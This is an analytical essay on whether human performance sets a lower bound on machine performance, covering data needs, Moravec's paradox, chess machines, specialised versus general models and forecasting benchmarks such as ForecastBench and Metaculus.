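A person who took in 2,000 words an hour, day and night, would need about 570,000 years to get through ten trillion words. A company can train a model on that much text in months and then run as many copies of the model as it likes. If it spends $100 million teaching a skill that customers use a billion times, the teaching costs ten cents per use. For common, well-documented tasks, needing far more data than a person does mainly makes the model more expensive to train.

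Developers can also generate experience for a model wherever a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker identifies the successes, and training makes those more likely. If the model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of including a success, and on a programming problem they may take minutes. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, it will almost certainly learn nothing from a thousand, so companies first pay experts to write worked examples.

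The method fails if each attempt takes a year, as it might for someone learning which young companies to invest in. Rare events are also a problem, because they leave few recordings to learn from. Few pilots ever lose both engines, for example, and a simulator can supply more recordings only if its designers know how the aircraft would behave.

Some skills have never been recorded. A potter can feel that the clay is about to collapse, but nobody has recorded the pressure on her fingertips. Robotics has a similar shortage of data. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work.

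Abundant data of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism behind this develops only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and they found that BabyLM models could not do it reliably. Training on enormous amounts of text therefore gives a model some of the quickness that a child has from the start, but not all of it, since companies still need hundreds of experts to teach a trained model each new professional skill.

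### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec noted that the abilities people find hardest were often the easiest to give to computers, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. Programs could play checkers or take intelligence tests like an adult, but engineers struggled to give a machine a one-year-old's ability to see and move. His explanation was that natural selection has made animals superb at perceiving and moving because they have been doing it for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old and people still do it badly.

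Erdil thinks age is only part of the explanation. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He suggests that selection did little to improve it, because an animal gains little from signalling well to others that signal badly. Engineers should find it hardest to match abilities that are old and that also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, because evolution has had both the time and the pressure to produce an excellent algorithm for them.

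Strong selection for a trait also tends to reduce how much people differ in it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil uses this to predict that, among tasks people have trained for equally, machines should take over soonest where the best people are furthest ahead of the typical person. He argues that this surprises us because we call a task easy when everyone does it about equally well.

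In December 2024, he used this picture to predict that automation would come relatively early to the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and other art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to take longer to automate.

Two years later, the order looks right. General models have proved results as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Models also write competent prose in any quantity, but writing is harder to score because there is no agreed way to show that they write novels as well as good novelists. Management is even harder to score, since a company's results depend on much besides its managers. Plumbing and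 surgery remain human jobs, and robots are still well short of the dexterity they require.

This was not a severe test, though, because in late 2024 chatbots could already write useful code and solve difficult mathematics problems, while robots were clumsy. Anyone who extended those trends would have predicted much the same order. The supply of data also explains this order. The internet is full of code and proofs, and computers can check both, but hardly anyone has recorded how a plumber's hands move during a repair.

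Vision helps distinguish between the two explanations. Recognising objects is an old ability that evolution strongly selected for, and people differ little in how well they do it. Yet machines became good at it in the 2010s, once they had millions of labelled photographs and fast enough chips. This is consistent with Erdil's view, because he also expects machines to do better where they can train on far more data than a person sees. But if enough data can make up for half a billion years of selection, his rule is mainly useful for tasks where data is scarce.

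### Has anyone tested the paradox?

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has properly tested whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. A proper test would rate a fair sample of tasks for difficulty to people and to machines, then look for a pattern. AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, and seldom mention those that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

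Suppose that of 1,000 tasks, 250 are easy for both people and machines, 250 are hard for both, 250 are hard only for people and 250 are hard only for machines. Across the whole set, how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for machines. But if researchers ignore the 500 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task will fit the paradox purely because of how the tasks were selected.

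This seems a decisive objection to the popular version, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is weaker against Erdil, because he claims only that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are weakly related at best, and he offers a measure, the spread between people, that someone could check on a fair sample. Until someone does, the only support for his rule is a plausible story and a few examples.

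The essay also disputes the evolutionary story. It argues that reasoning may be recent but builds on everything animals had already learned about the world, and that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without that foundation. The essay is right that the programs Moravec found impressive worked only in tiny worlds with complete rules, such as stacking blocks. But language models have since acquired much of the missing common sense from text, without an animal's experience of seeing and moving, so the foundation need not come from a body.

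The essay's broader claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth has proved false in mathematics, where people had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. The set of tasks that are hard for both humans and AI has also proved less stable than the essay assumed. The essay gave undeciphered ancient scripts as an example of a problem with essentially no progress. In the autumn of 2026, people using general models solved dozens of historical ciphers, as AFP (2026) reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. The essay's example still holds, because a cipher usually hides a known language, while an ancient script may record a lost one.

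The essay's suggestion about verifiers has held up best. According to the essay, a machine can play millions of games of chess and learn at once who won, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and quickly find out which were good. The most impressive results of 2026 came in mathematics, where a program can check a proof line by line. Progress has been slower on work without such a check. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task, and the models tended to settle for their first attempt.

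## Does building a device for one task make the task easier?

The usual argument that specialisation helps is that a chess machine can devote all its resources to chess, while a chess player's brain runs on about 20 watts and must also control her breathing, posture and movement. Part of this argument is certain. Narrowing the goal can never lower P*(R), the best score that any program could reach with a machine's resources. An engineer who needs only one task can still use any program that does it along with a hundred others, and she can also use programs that would fail at the others.

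Engineers who build a device for one task usually also restrict how it can do that task. They train it only on examples of the task, give it only the sensors they expect it to need, and build in assumptions that may not hold for other tasks. Any of these choices can leave out something people use to do the task.

### Chess

In the 1950s, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon thought a successful chess machine would get to the core of human intellect, and early programs were designed to imitate how people think about the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997 without imitating human thinking.

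Deep Blue worked through its possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies and so on, and scored every position at the end. It then chose the move that led to the best position it could force. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining 35^12 positions, or about 3 × 10^18. At 200 million positions a second, that would take more than 500 years.

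A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning makes the search feasible. Once the program finds a reply that wins its queen, it can skip all the other replies to that move. When it tries the best moves first, the number of positions falls to about 2 × 35^6, or 4 × 10^9, which it can search in less than 20 seconds. Deep Blue had about three minutes for each move, and it used the extra time to follow checks, captures and other forcing moves much further, sometimes to a depth of 40.

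Most of this speed came from 480 chips that could do nothing except chess, whose design Hsu describes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second and spent about ten clock cycles on each position, where a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions. Each chip used about one watt, so together they drew about 24 times as much power as a human brain.

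Hsu estimated that the whole system sustained the equivalent of 8 trillion instructions a second. If an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, that is less than 1% of Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and slightly below the bottom of his range. (IBM's *Deep Blue* gives only 11.38 billion FLOP/s, presumably because the chess chips did little arithmetic on decimal numbers.) The inference from human ability to machine success applies only to machines with more capacity than a brain, but Deep Blue won even though it probably had less.

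Speed alone had not been enough to beat Kasparov. An earlier version of Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to him 4 to 2 in 1996. The score was level after four games, but he then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* that after this defeat they judged the search good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on how the machine scored positions. They increased the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and several of the new ones dealt with faults that Kasparov or the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had exposed. In the rematch the search averaged 126 million positions a second, not much more than the old machine's top speed.

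The team also changed the importance of various features between the games of the rematch because, Hsu said, people learn from game to game and computers did not learn very well. So although the machine could only play chess, engineers with general intelligence did some of the adapting to Kasparov.

Better programs later made the special chips unnecessary. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish, a free chess program, could match Deep Blue while running on a 100-megahertz personal computer from 1994. By Hsu's way of counting, that is about 1/80,000 of the computing Deep Blue used. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports a 2020 estimate that the same program would be rated about 3,000 on a typical personal computer of 1997. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*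 (2020).

The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates a recent version of Stockfish between 3553 and 3665, but these ratings come from games between programs, so they are hard to compare with human ratings. Handicap games are a better guide. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14 to 2 to the program Leela when it started each game without a knight, and 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) lists 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses for the program in fast games that it started without a rook, against opponents with an average rating of 2714.

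### Assumptions that fit the task

The no-free-lunch theorems help explain why built-in knowledge of a task is so useful. They show that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a machine has to learn which tomatoes are ready to eat. The tomatoes come in four stages, from green to deep red, and each stage is either ready or not, which makes 16 possible patterns. If an engineer tells the machine that stage two is ready, eight patterns remain. Stage three is ready in four of them and not ready in the other four, so if all the patterns are equally likely, no method can predict stage three better than a coin toss. The same is true of stages one and four.

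She then builds in the assumption that a ready tomato stays ready as it gets redder. Only five of the 16 patterns fit this assumption, and only two of those have stage two ready. Both also have stages three and four ready, so one example of a ready stage-two tomato settles three answers. She sells the same machine to a banana importer, whose fruit goes from green to yellow to brown to black. When she tells it that yellow bananas are ready, the built-in assumption makes it wrongly accept black ones too.

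Deep Blue was built on assumptions that hold in chess: two players take turns, neither can hide anything, and whatever is good for one is bad for the other. Its method of looking ahead would fail at poker, where the other player's cards are hidden. Its chips were even more rigid. They generated moves with an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, which Campbell and colleagues describe as a silicon chessboard, and nobody could add features to a chip after it was made.

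The theorems don't rule out a general learner that is good at the problems people care about. They give equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all of those have no pattern, like a telephone directory filled with random numbers. The problems people care about have a lot in common. Objects mostly stay where they are, for example, and things that look alike tend to behave alike. A learner that assumes this much can do well on a huge range of tasks. As Guerzhoy points out, how far learning from examples can succeed depends on what our universe happens to be like. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict whether narrow or broad assumptions will do better on a particular task.

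### Tasks that need most of what a person knows

AI researchers call a task AI-complete if a machine would need general human-level ability to do it properly. They took the name from NP-complete problems, which could all be solved quickly if any one of them could. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody has a comparable test for AI-completeness, so the label is an informal judgement.

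Translation is the classic example. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described a boy who finds his toy box in the pen. Many languages have different words for a writing pen and a playpen. To choose the right one, a translator has to know roughly how big toy boxes are. A programmer could add that fact to a translation program, but the next sentence might depend on how long soup stays hot, or on what people say to a colleague they dislike. Bar-Hillel thought that giving a machine all this knowledge was hopeless.

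Driving can be similar when conditions are unusual. Most of the time a driver only has to follow the lane, obey the signs and avoid other vehicles. But one night she might come to a flooded road where a man in a dressing gown is standing at the edge of the water, waving his arms. She has to work out, without having been taught this in her driving lessons, that he probably lives nearby and is warning her, not asking for a lift.

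Often only the hardest cases of a task require general intelligence. Specialised translation programs were useful long before machines had much general knowledge, because most sentences can be translated without knowing facts such as the size of a toy box. A car that can stop and call for help when something strange happens may also do most of its driving with narrow abilities. And people have sometimes been too quick to assume that a task requires general intelligence, as Newell, Shaw and Simon were with chess.

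Today's language models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly because their developers trained them on text about almost everything. He was right that good translation needs general knowledge, but he mistakenly thought machines could never have it.

### Specialised and general systems compared

General training can beat narrow training even on the narrow task. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried two purpose-built systems on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. The systems solved four of the six problems, taking up to three days on some, and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

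A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, read the new problems in ordinary English, solved five of the six within the contest's four and a half hours, and scored 35. Purpose-built systems were still competitive then. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five. By the autumn of 2026, the most famous results came from general models, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's model Claude. General models still differ in what they do best. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. The same model scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

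Other differences confound this comparison between general and narrow training. The general models came later, and their developers trained them heavily on mathematics and could spend far more on them because they have so many uses. Specialised software also contributed to the work. A general model can propose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people quickly trusted this one because Lean's checker, which only verifies formal reasoning, had accepted every line.

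*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models could appraise medical research papers, and compared models with extra medical training against the general models they came from. The two models in each pair are about the same size, which makes this a fairer test. Only one pair differed by more than chance could explain, and in several cases the general model did better. However, the models were small, and some of the medical ones got barely one question in eight completely right.

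*PsychiatryBench* (2025) compared Google's medical model MedGemma with much larger general models. MedGemma averaged 78.5% across the psychiatric tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, where the answer was a label from a fixed list. But it trailed the leading general models on more open-ended tasks, scoring 81.7% on planning a patient's care and 87.7% on answering a sequence of questions about a case, while they reached about 96%.

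Specialist models for medical images have the banana problem. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that they often did better than general models on the kinds of image they had trained on, but did poorly on rare kinds, for which general models were a reasonable alternative. None of these tests shows how the models perform in a hospital. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reported that there was still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in everyday practice. All four papers date from 2025, and general models have improved a good deal since.

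In chess, specialised programs are still far ahead of general models. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google expects programs such as Stockfish to beat every leading general model "without a doubt". On chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the best general model in late 2026, a version of Gemini 4, was rated about 2243, the level of a good club player. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1867. These ratings are rough, because some models had played only a dozen games. But a GPT-3.5 model from 2023 ranked above most later models, so general progress has not reliably made language models better at chess.

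In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small general language model to one of Leela's chess networks and trained the pair, named QUEEN, to recommend a move and give reasons for it. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, almost level with the median grandmaster's 2730 on the chess site Lichess. GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly a thousand times as many parameters, reached 2071. To see how much the chess network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it at an early stage of training with a written list of where the pieces stood. The rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same as a model that had lost every game.

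QUEEN was weaker at explanation, the broader half of its job. Bhaskar and colleagues had a language model grade explanations out of five for their use of chess ideas, and QUEEN scored 2.76 while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61.

These differences probably arise because some tasks depend more than others on outside knowledge. Knowledge of other subjects would not help Stockfish look another move ahead. But a proof may need an idea from a distant branch of mathematics, and a psychiatrist may learn the most from a patient's passing remark about her new job.

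### Where the task ends

When Deep Blue played Kasparov, a member of the IBM team moved its pieces. Nobody objected, because the difficulty of chess is in choosing the moves.

Folding laundry is different because much of the difficulty is in handling the cloth. A person uses her eyes, her muscles and her skin, which has roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand, so her score depends on her body as well as her brain. The resources C that a machine needs to match her performance must therefore include something that does the body's work, which extra computation cannot replace.

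Suppose half the sleeves in a pile have a twist in the lining, and a robot's camera gives the same pictures whether the twist is there or not. Any program will then treat the two kinds of sleeve alike, so it can be right about only half of them, however much computing power it has. A person feels the twist with her fingers, and a robot with a good enough touch sensor could detect it too.

When a robot fails to fold a shirt, an engineer can find out whether its body or its program is at fault by having a person operate it by remote control, using only the robot's sensors. If the person can fold the shirt, the body is good enough and the program is at fault. If not, faster chips probably won't help.

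A purpose-built body can also be an advantage, particularly when engineers can change the task. A washing machine cleans clothes without hands and without scrubbing them. Commercial laundries fold sheets by machine, but workers often still feed the sheets in flat, which takes fingers.

The remote-control test suggests a general rule: specialisation strengthens the inference from human ability to machine ability if a skilled person could still do the task well without everything the device will lack. For example, a grandmaster who knew about nothing but chess would still play at grandmaster level. In such cases, the device gives up nothing that the person's performance depended on, and it can use the resources it saves for the task.

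If a person with only the device's knowledge and inputs would do the task badly, human ability is no longer a lower bound on what the device can do, however many FLOP/s it has. For example, a translator who had memorised two dictionaries but didn't know how big a toy box is would read "pen" in "The box was in the pen" as a fountain pen rather than a playpen. The engineer then has to supply what is missing, perhaps by training the device more broadly or adding a sensor, or find a substitute. Deep Blue's designers substituted a search of 126 million positions a second for a grandmaster's judgement.

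## What counts as doing the task at least as well as a person?

A grandmaster, a club player and someone who learned the rules last week set very different lower bounds on how well a machine can play chess. The inequality P*(R) ≥ H holds for each of them if H is that person's score and the machine has enough resources to copy that person's procedure. So the claim that a machine can do a task "at least as well as people" has no definite meaning until we specify the people, their time limit, their tools and the scoring method.

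### Which people, and under what conditions?

Forecasting world events is a useful example, because many people and AI systems have answered the same questions. Entrants on the website Metaculus estimate the probability of events such as election results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one AI system came 37th of 551 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in summer 2025, but also 37th of the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

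The answer also depends on whether the comparison is with individuals or a team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with AI systems on the same questions. Individually, four of the professionals ranked above every AI system. But the ten professionals' pooled forecasts were almost level with those of the ten best systems, while a pool of all 274 systems did far worse.

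Raising the floor to include more human work requires a larger machine. If copying one brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, then copying an hour of one person's work takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and copying the work of ten people over a 40-hour week takes 400 times as much.

The time allowed also matters in practice. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says that a forecast from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, can take a week and cost more than $10,000. The start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. An AI system that loses to a week of superforecasters' work might still beat what they could produce in ten minutes.

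*AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people, whose forecasts became 24 to 28% more accurate when they had an assistant based on the language model GPT-4 Turbo. If people may use AI, the lower bound they set rises whenever AI improves, and a machine can never do much better than a person who is free to copy its answer.

### A disputed baseline

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and the rest come from forecasting sites, including prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the price implies that the event has about a 60% chance of happening.

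In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

The human forecasts dated from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a single round of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving machines with old human forecasts. The institute had listed the same weakness among its caveats, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

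A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that the test is biased in favor of people. It compares a single model with the median forecast of many people, and taking the median cancels out much of the error in individual forecasts.

The superforecasters' published score has also moved. In Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst traces a fall of 4.7 points in four months, although the forecasts never changed. ForecastBench measures error by the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For market questions it then calculates

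score = 100 × (1 − √(M + a))

where M is the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, and a is the forecaster's error minus the market's error on the questions the forecaster answered. For the superforecasters, a is −0.0173. In April 2026, M was about 0.056, which gave them 80.3. By August, harder questions had raised M to 0.077, and their score was 75.6.

Cassi's system scored 76.6 that month. Comparing this with the April figure would wrongly put people ahead. But the change in M does not explain why Cassi's system overtook people, because all scores on a given day use the same M.

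Dominus's more serious point is that the superforecasters and many of the AI systems could use a recent market price for each question as a tool. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and simply submitting the price would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their scores therefore mostly measure the skill of the market's traders, and the two are competing over the few points that remain.

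### Who decides what the right answer is?

In chess, the rules settle who has won. A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and a forecast event either happens or doesn't. Success at these tasks doesn't depend on people's opinions, so it is possible to show that a machine does better than every person.

Other tasks are defined only by what people do. Granger (2017), in *How Brains Are Built*, gives the example of automated telephone operators. We know they could recognise speech better only because human operators do, and nobody has a formal specification of the task. To score a machine, engineers ask people to transcribe speech and count how often the machine's transcript matches theirs.

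Suppose people transcribe a recording of 1,000 words and get 40 of them wrong, and others are then scored by how many words match that transcript. A machine that transcribes every word correctly will score 960. A listener who makes 20 of the same 40 mistakes and gets everything else right will score 980. Human ability is still a lower bound here, since a copy of that listener would also score 980. But agreement with the transcript can't show that a machine is better than the people who wrote it, and may rank such a machine below them.

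Engineers can correct a transcript by asking the speaker what he said. They have no similar way to check whether a remark was rude, because there may be no fact about rudeness beyond how people take the remark.

The purpose of some tasks is to produce a response in a person. Suppose a man comes home from his brother's funeral, and a friend phones to comfort him. If success means that he feels better that evening, no answer key limits a machine's score, and it could in principle comfort him more than the friend does. But part of the comfort may come from knowing that his friend took the trouble to call, in which case the same words will comfort him less if he knows that a machine produced them. A trial has to reveal the source to include this effect, because otherwise it compares only the words. If the goal is comfort from a friend, a machine fails by definition, even if it perfectly copies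 the friend's brain.

The timing of the measurement matters as well. Flattery might cheer him up for an evening and leave him lonelier a month later.

### Does a perfect imitation have to be competent?

One way to avoid choosing a measure is to ask whether anyone can tell the machine's work from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) base a forecasting method on this idea in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Epoch AI calls the method the direct approach. They assume that a model whose output is indistinguishable from a person's must be at least as competent as that person. The computation needed to train a perfect imitator is then an upper limit on the computation needed to match people at the task.

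One measure of imitation is how much output a judge has to see before identifying the source. Suppose that each token of a model's text is, on average, 1% less probable coming from a person than from the model. An ideal judge starts at even odds and multiplies them by 1.01 for every token. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, which takes about 220 tokens, because 1.01^220 is roughly 9. A human judge misses most of the evidence, and if she learns a tenth as much from each token, she needs about 2,200 tokens.

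In the Chinchilla scaling law, L − E is the part of a model's prediction error that a larger model and more data can remove. It is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. If more training makes L − E ten times smaller, the judge needs ten times as much text to decide.

To turn this into a date, Barnett and Besiroglu had to estimate how much slower people are than an ideal judge, and how long an imitation must stay convincing before the model could transform the economy. They asked their colleagues at Epoch, whose answers ranged from about 10 to 290 times slower for the first and from about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens for the second. Barnett and Besiroglu called the result highly speculative. They had not tested the method on tasks machines had already mastered, though they suggested trying it on chess and Go.

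The assumption is plausible in only one direction. As they point out, a program can be excellent at Go and play nothing like a person, so a machine may match people long before it can imitate them. The method therefore gives an upper limit.

It is only approximately true that a machine which can pass for an expert is as good as one. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess model that a judge needs 250 moves, on average, to tell from a grandmaster. Since nearly all games are shorter than that, they expect the model to play about as well as a grandmaster. But suppose it plays exactly like one except that it gives away its queen once every 250 moves on average, and the judge notices at once. If it makes 40 moves a game, it will throw away about one game in seven. To be as good as a grandmaster, the model has to pass for one for much longer than a single game.

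This problem is worse when a rare mistake does serious damage or is hard to see. A 300-page proof with one false step may look just like a mathematician's work to a judge who doesn't check that step. Barnett and Besiroglu allow judges any tools and unlimited time, which would solve the problem, but a judge who can check every step doesn't need to ask who wrote the proof.

Imitation also can't make a model better than the people it imitates, since a perfect copy of a person's work is no better than the original.

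### How close are people to the limit?

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult never loses. Nobody knows how much headroom most tasks have, and people disagree sharply about how much there is in forecasting.

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with simple formulas on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. One of the football formulas starts with the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 4 of theirs, the winning rates differ by 50 points, so the formula adds 25 points and gives the home team an 83% chance.

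When Goel and colleagues used this formula to predict the points difference at the end of a game, it was typically wrong by 13.7 points. The Las Vegas betting market, with its money and inside knowledge, was wrong by 13.3 points, which is 3% better. For films' box-office takings, the market's advantage was 6%. Goel and colleagues suggested that prediction may have severe limits.

Daniel Reeves returned to this result in July 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves argues that most events people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so he expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting in the next couple of years. He allows that a real superintelligence might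 be different. He thinks forecasting is an exception, and that AI will eventually be far better than people at most things.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that the 3% looks small because of what it leaves out. A formula that uses only which team is at home is wrong by 14.5 points. Adding how good both teams are cuts the error by 0.8 points, and moving from that formula to the market cuts it by another 0.4. The market therefore adds half as much as knowing who is playing. The film comparison is similar, because the simple formula already includes how many screens are showing the film and how many people are searching for it online.

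He adds that sports leagues work hard to make games unpredictable, for instance by capping what teams can spend on players. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The markets were still only 2 to 4% better than the formula.

Alexander's better evidence comes from Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The football market improves on that by 0.04, while professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on it by 0.13. World events are evidently more predictable than football, so we can't use football to infer the limit on how well world events can be predicted.

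### Alexander's three anchors

To estimate the limit, Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores about 100. He supposes that the best possible AI would beat the best people by as much as some earlier advance beat what came before it. To show what the resulting scores mean in practice, he imagines an event that will happen and that a market puts at 50%, and estimates the average probability each AI would give it.

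| Size of the improvement | Highest score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formulas to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Professional forecasters to Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Human chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

The chess anchor uses handicaps. By Alexander's account, programs can now give the best players an advantage worth 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. That is about three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster, so he allows for about three times the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals. (Leela's fast games without a rook would suggest an even larger gap in chess.)

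An improvement of 4 to 12 percentage points is larger than it looks. Suppose a forecaster is well calibrated, so that 64% of the events she puts at 64% happen. On questions where the market probability is 50%, she says 64% half the time and 36% the other half. Among the events that happen, 64% are ones she put at 64% and the rest are ones she put at 36%, so her average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. Even Alexander's lowest anchor is thus consistent with a forecaster who regularly disagrees with the market by 14 points.

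The anchors are fragile, though. Samotsvety's score of 50 is based on its own records, and one of Alexander's reviewers thought 40 more realistic in messier conditions. At 40, its lead over the professionals would be 5 points instead of 15, the second anchor would drop from 65 to 45, and the chess anchor would drop from 85 to about 55. Alexander also admits that he guessed some of the scores with rough arithmetic. More fundamentally, all three anchors are analogies with earlier improvements, and none measures how predictable the world is. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

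Some other evidence supports his view. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that AI forecasters still have faults that should be easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages. A forecaster that matches the best people despite such faults has probably not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If that was skill, market prices must be less accurate than they could be. But it was also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the luckiest of many traders would have similar returns without skill.

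Forecasts about AI itself show more clearly that there is room to improve on the best forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander says that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single surprise proves little, but a better forecaster could correct errors that keep going in the same direction. Some experts told Alexander that these errors may amount to one large mistake, since all AI abilities tend to advance together.

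### The latest scores

AI now does nearly as well as people on ordinary forecasting questions. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's team of AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points a question. By spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25 points, and Wilson put the gap that summer at 0.26. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, though the tournament is open and the people who enter it are not necessarily the world's best.

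Reeves and Alexander both expected AI to reach the human level, so these scores do not yet favour either view. If there is little room to improve on the human level, the AI scores should level off just above the professionals'. The latest change is too small to distinguish from noise, so it is not evidence that the scores are levelling off.

The scores also cover only some kinds of forecast. About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The Metaculus Cup covers only about the next four months, and the room for improvement surely depends on how far ahead the forecast is. For example, no one's weather forecasts are better than chance beyond about 15 days.

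### Predicting the next word

People are probably much further from the limit when they guess the next word of a text, a skill that nobody's survival ever depended on and no school teaches. Language models were better at this by the early 2020s. A person who reads "She put the kettle on the" may guess "stove", but she has little idea whether "hob" should get a probability of 5% or 0.5%. A model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It has also been trained on far more text than anyone could read, and it can adjust to an author's favourite words within a page.

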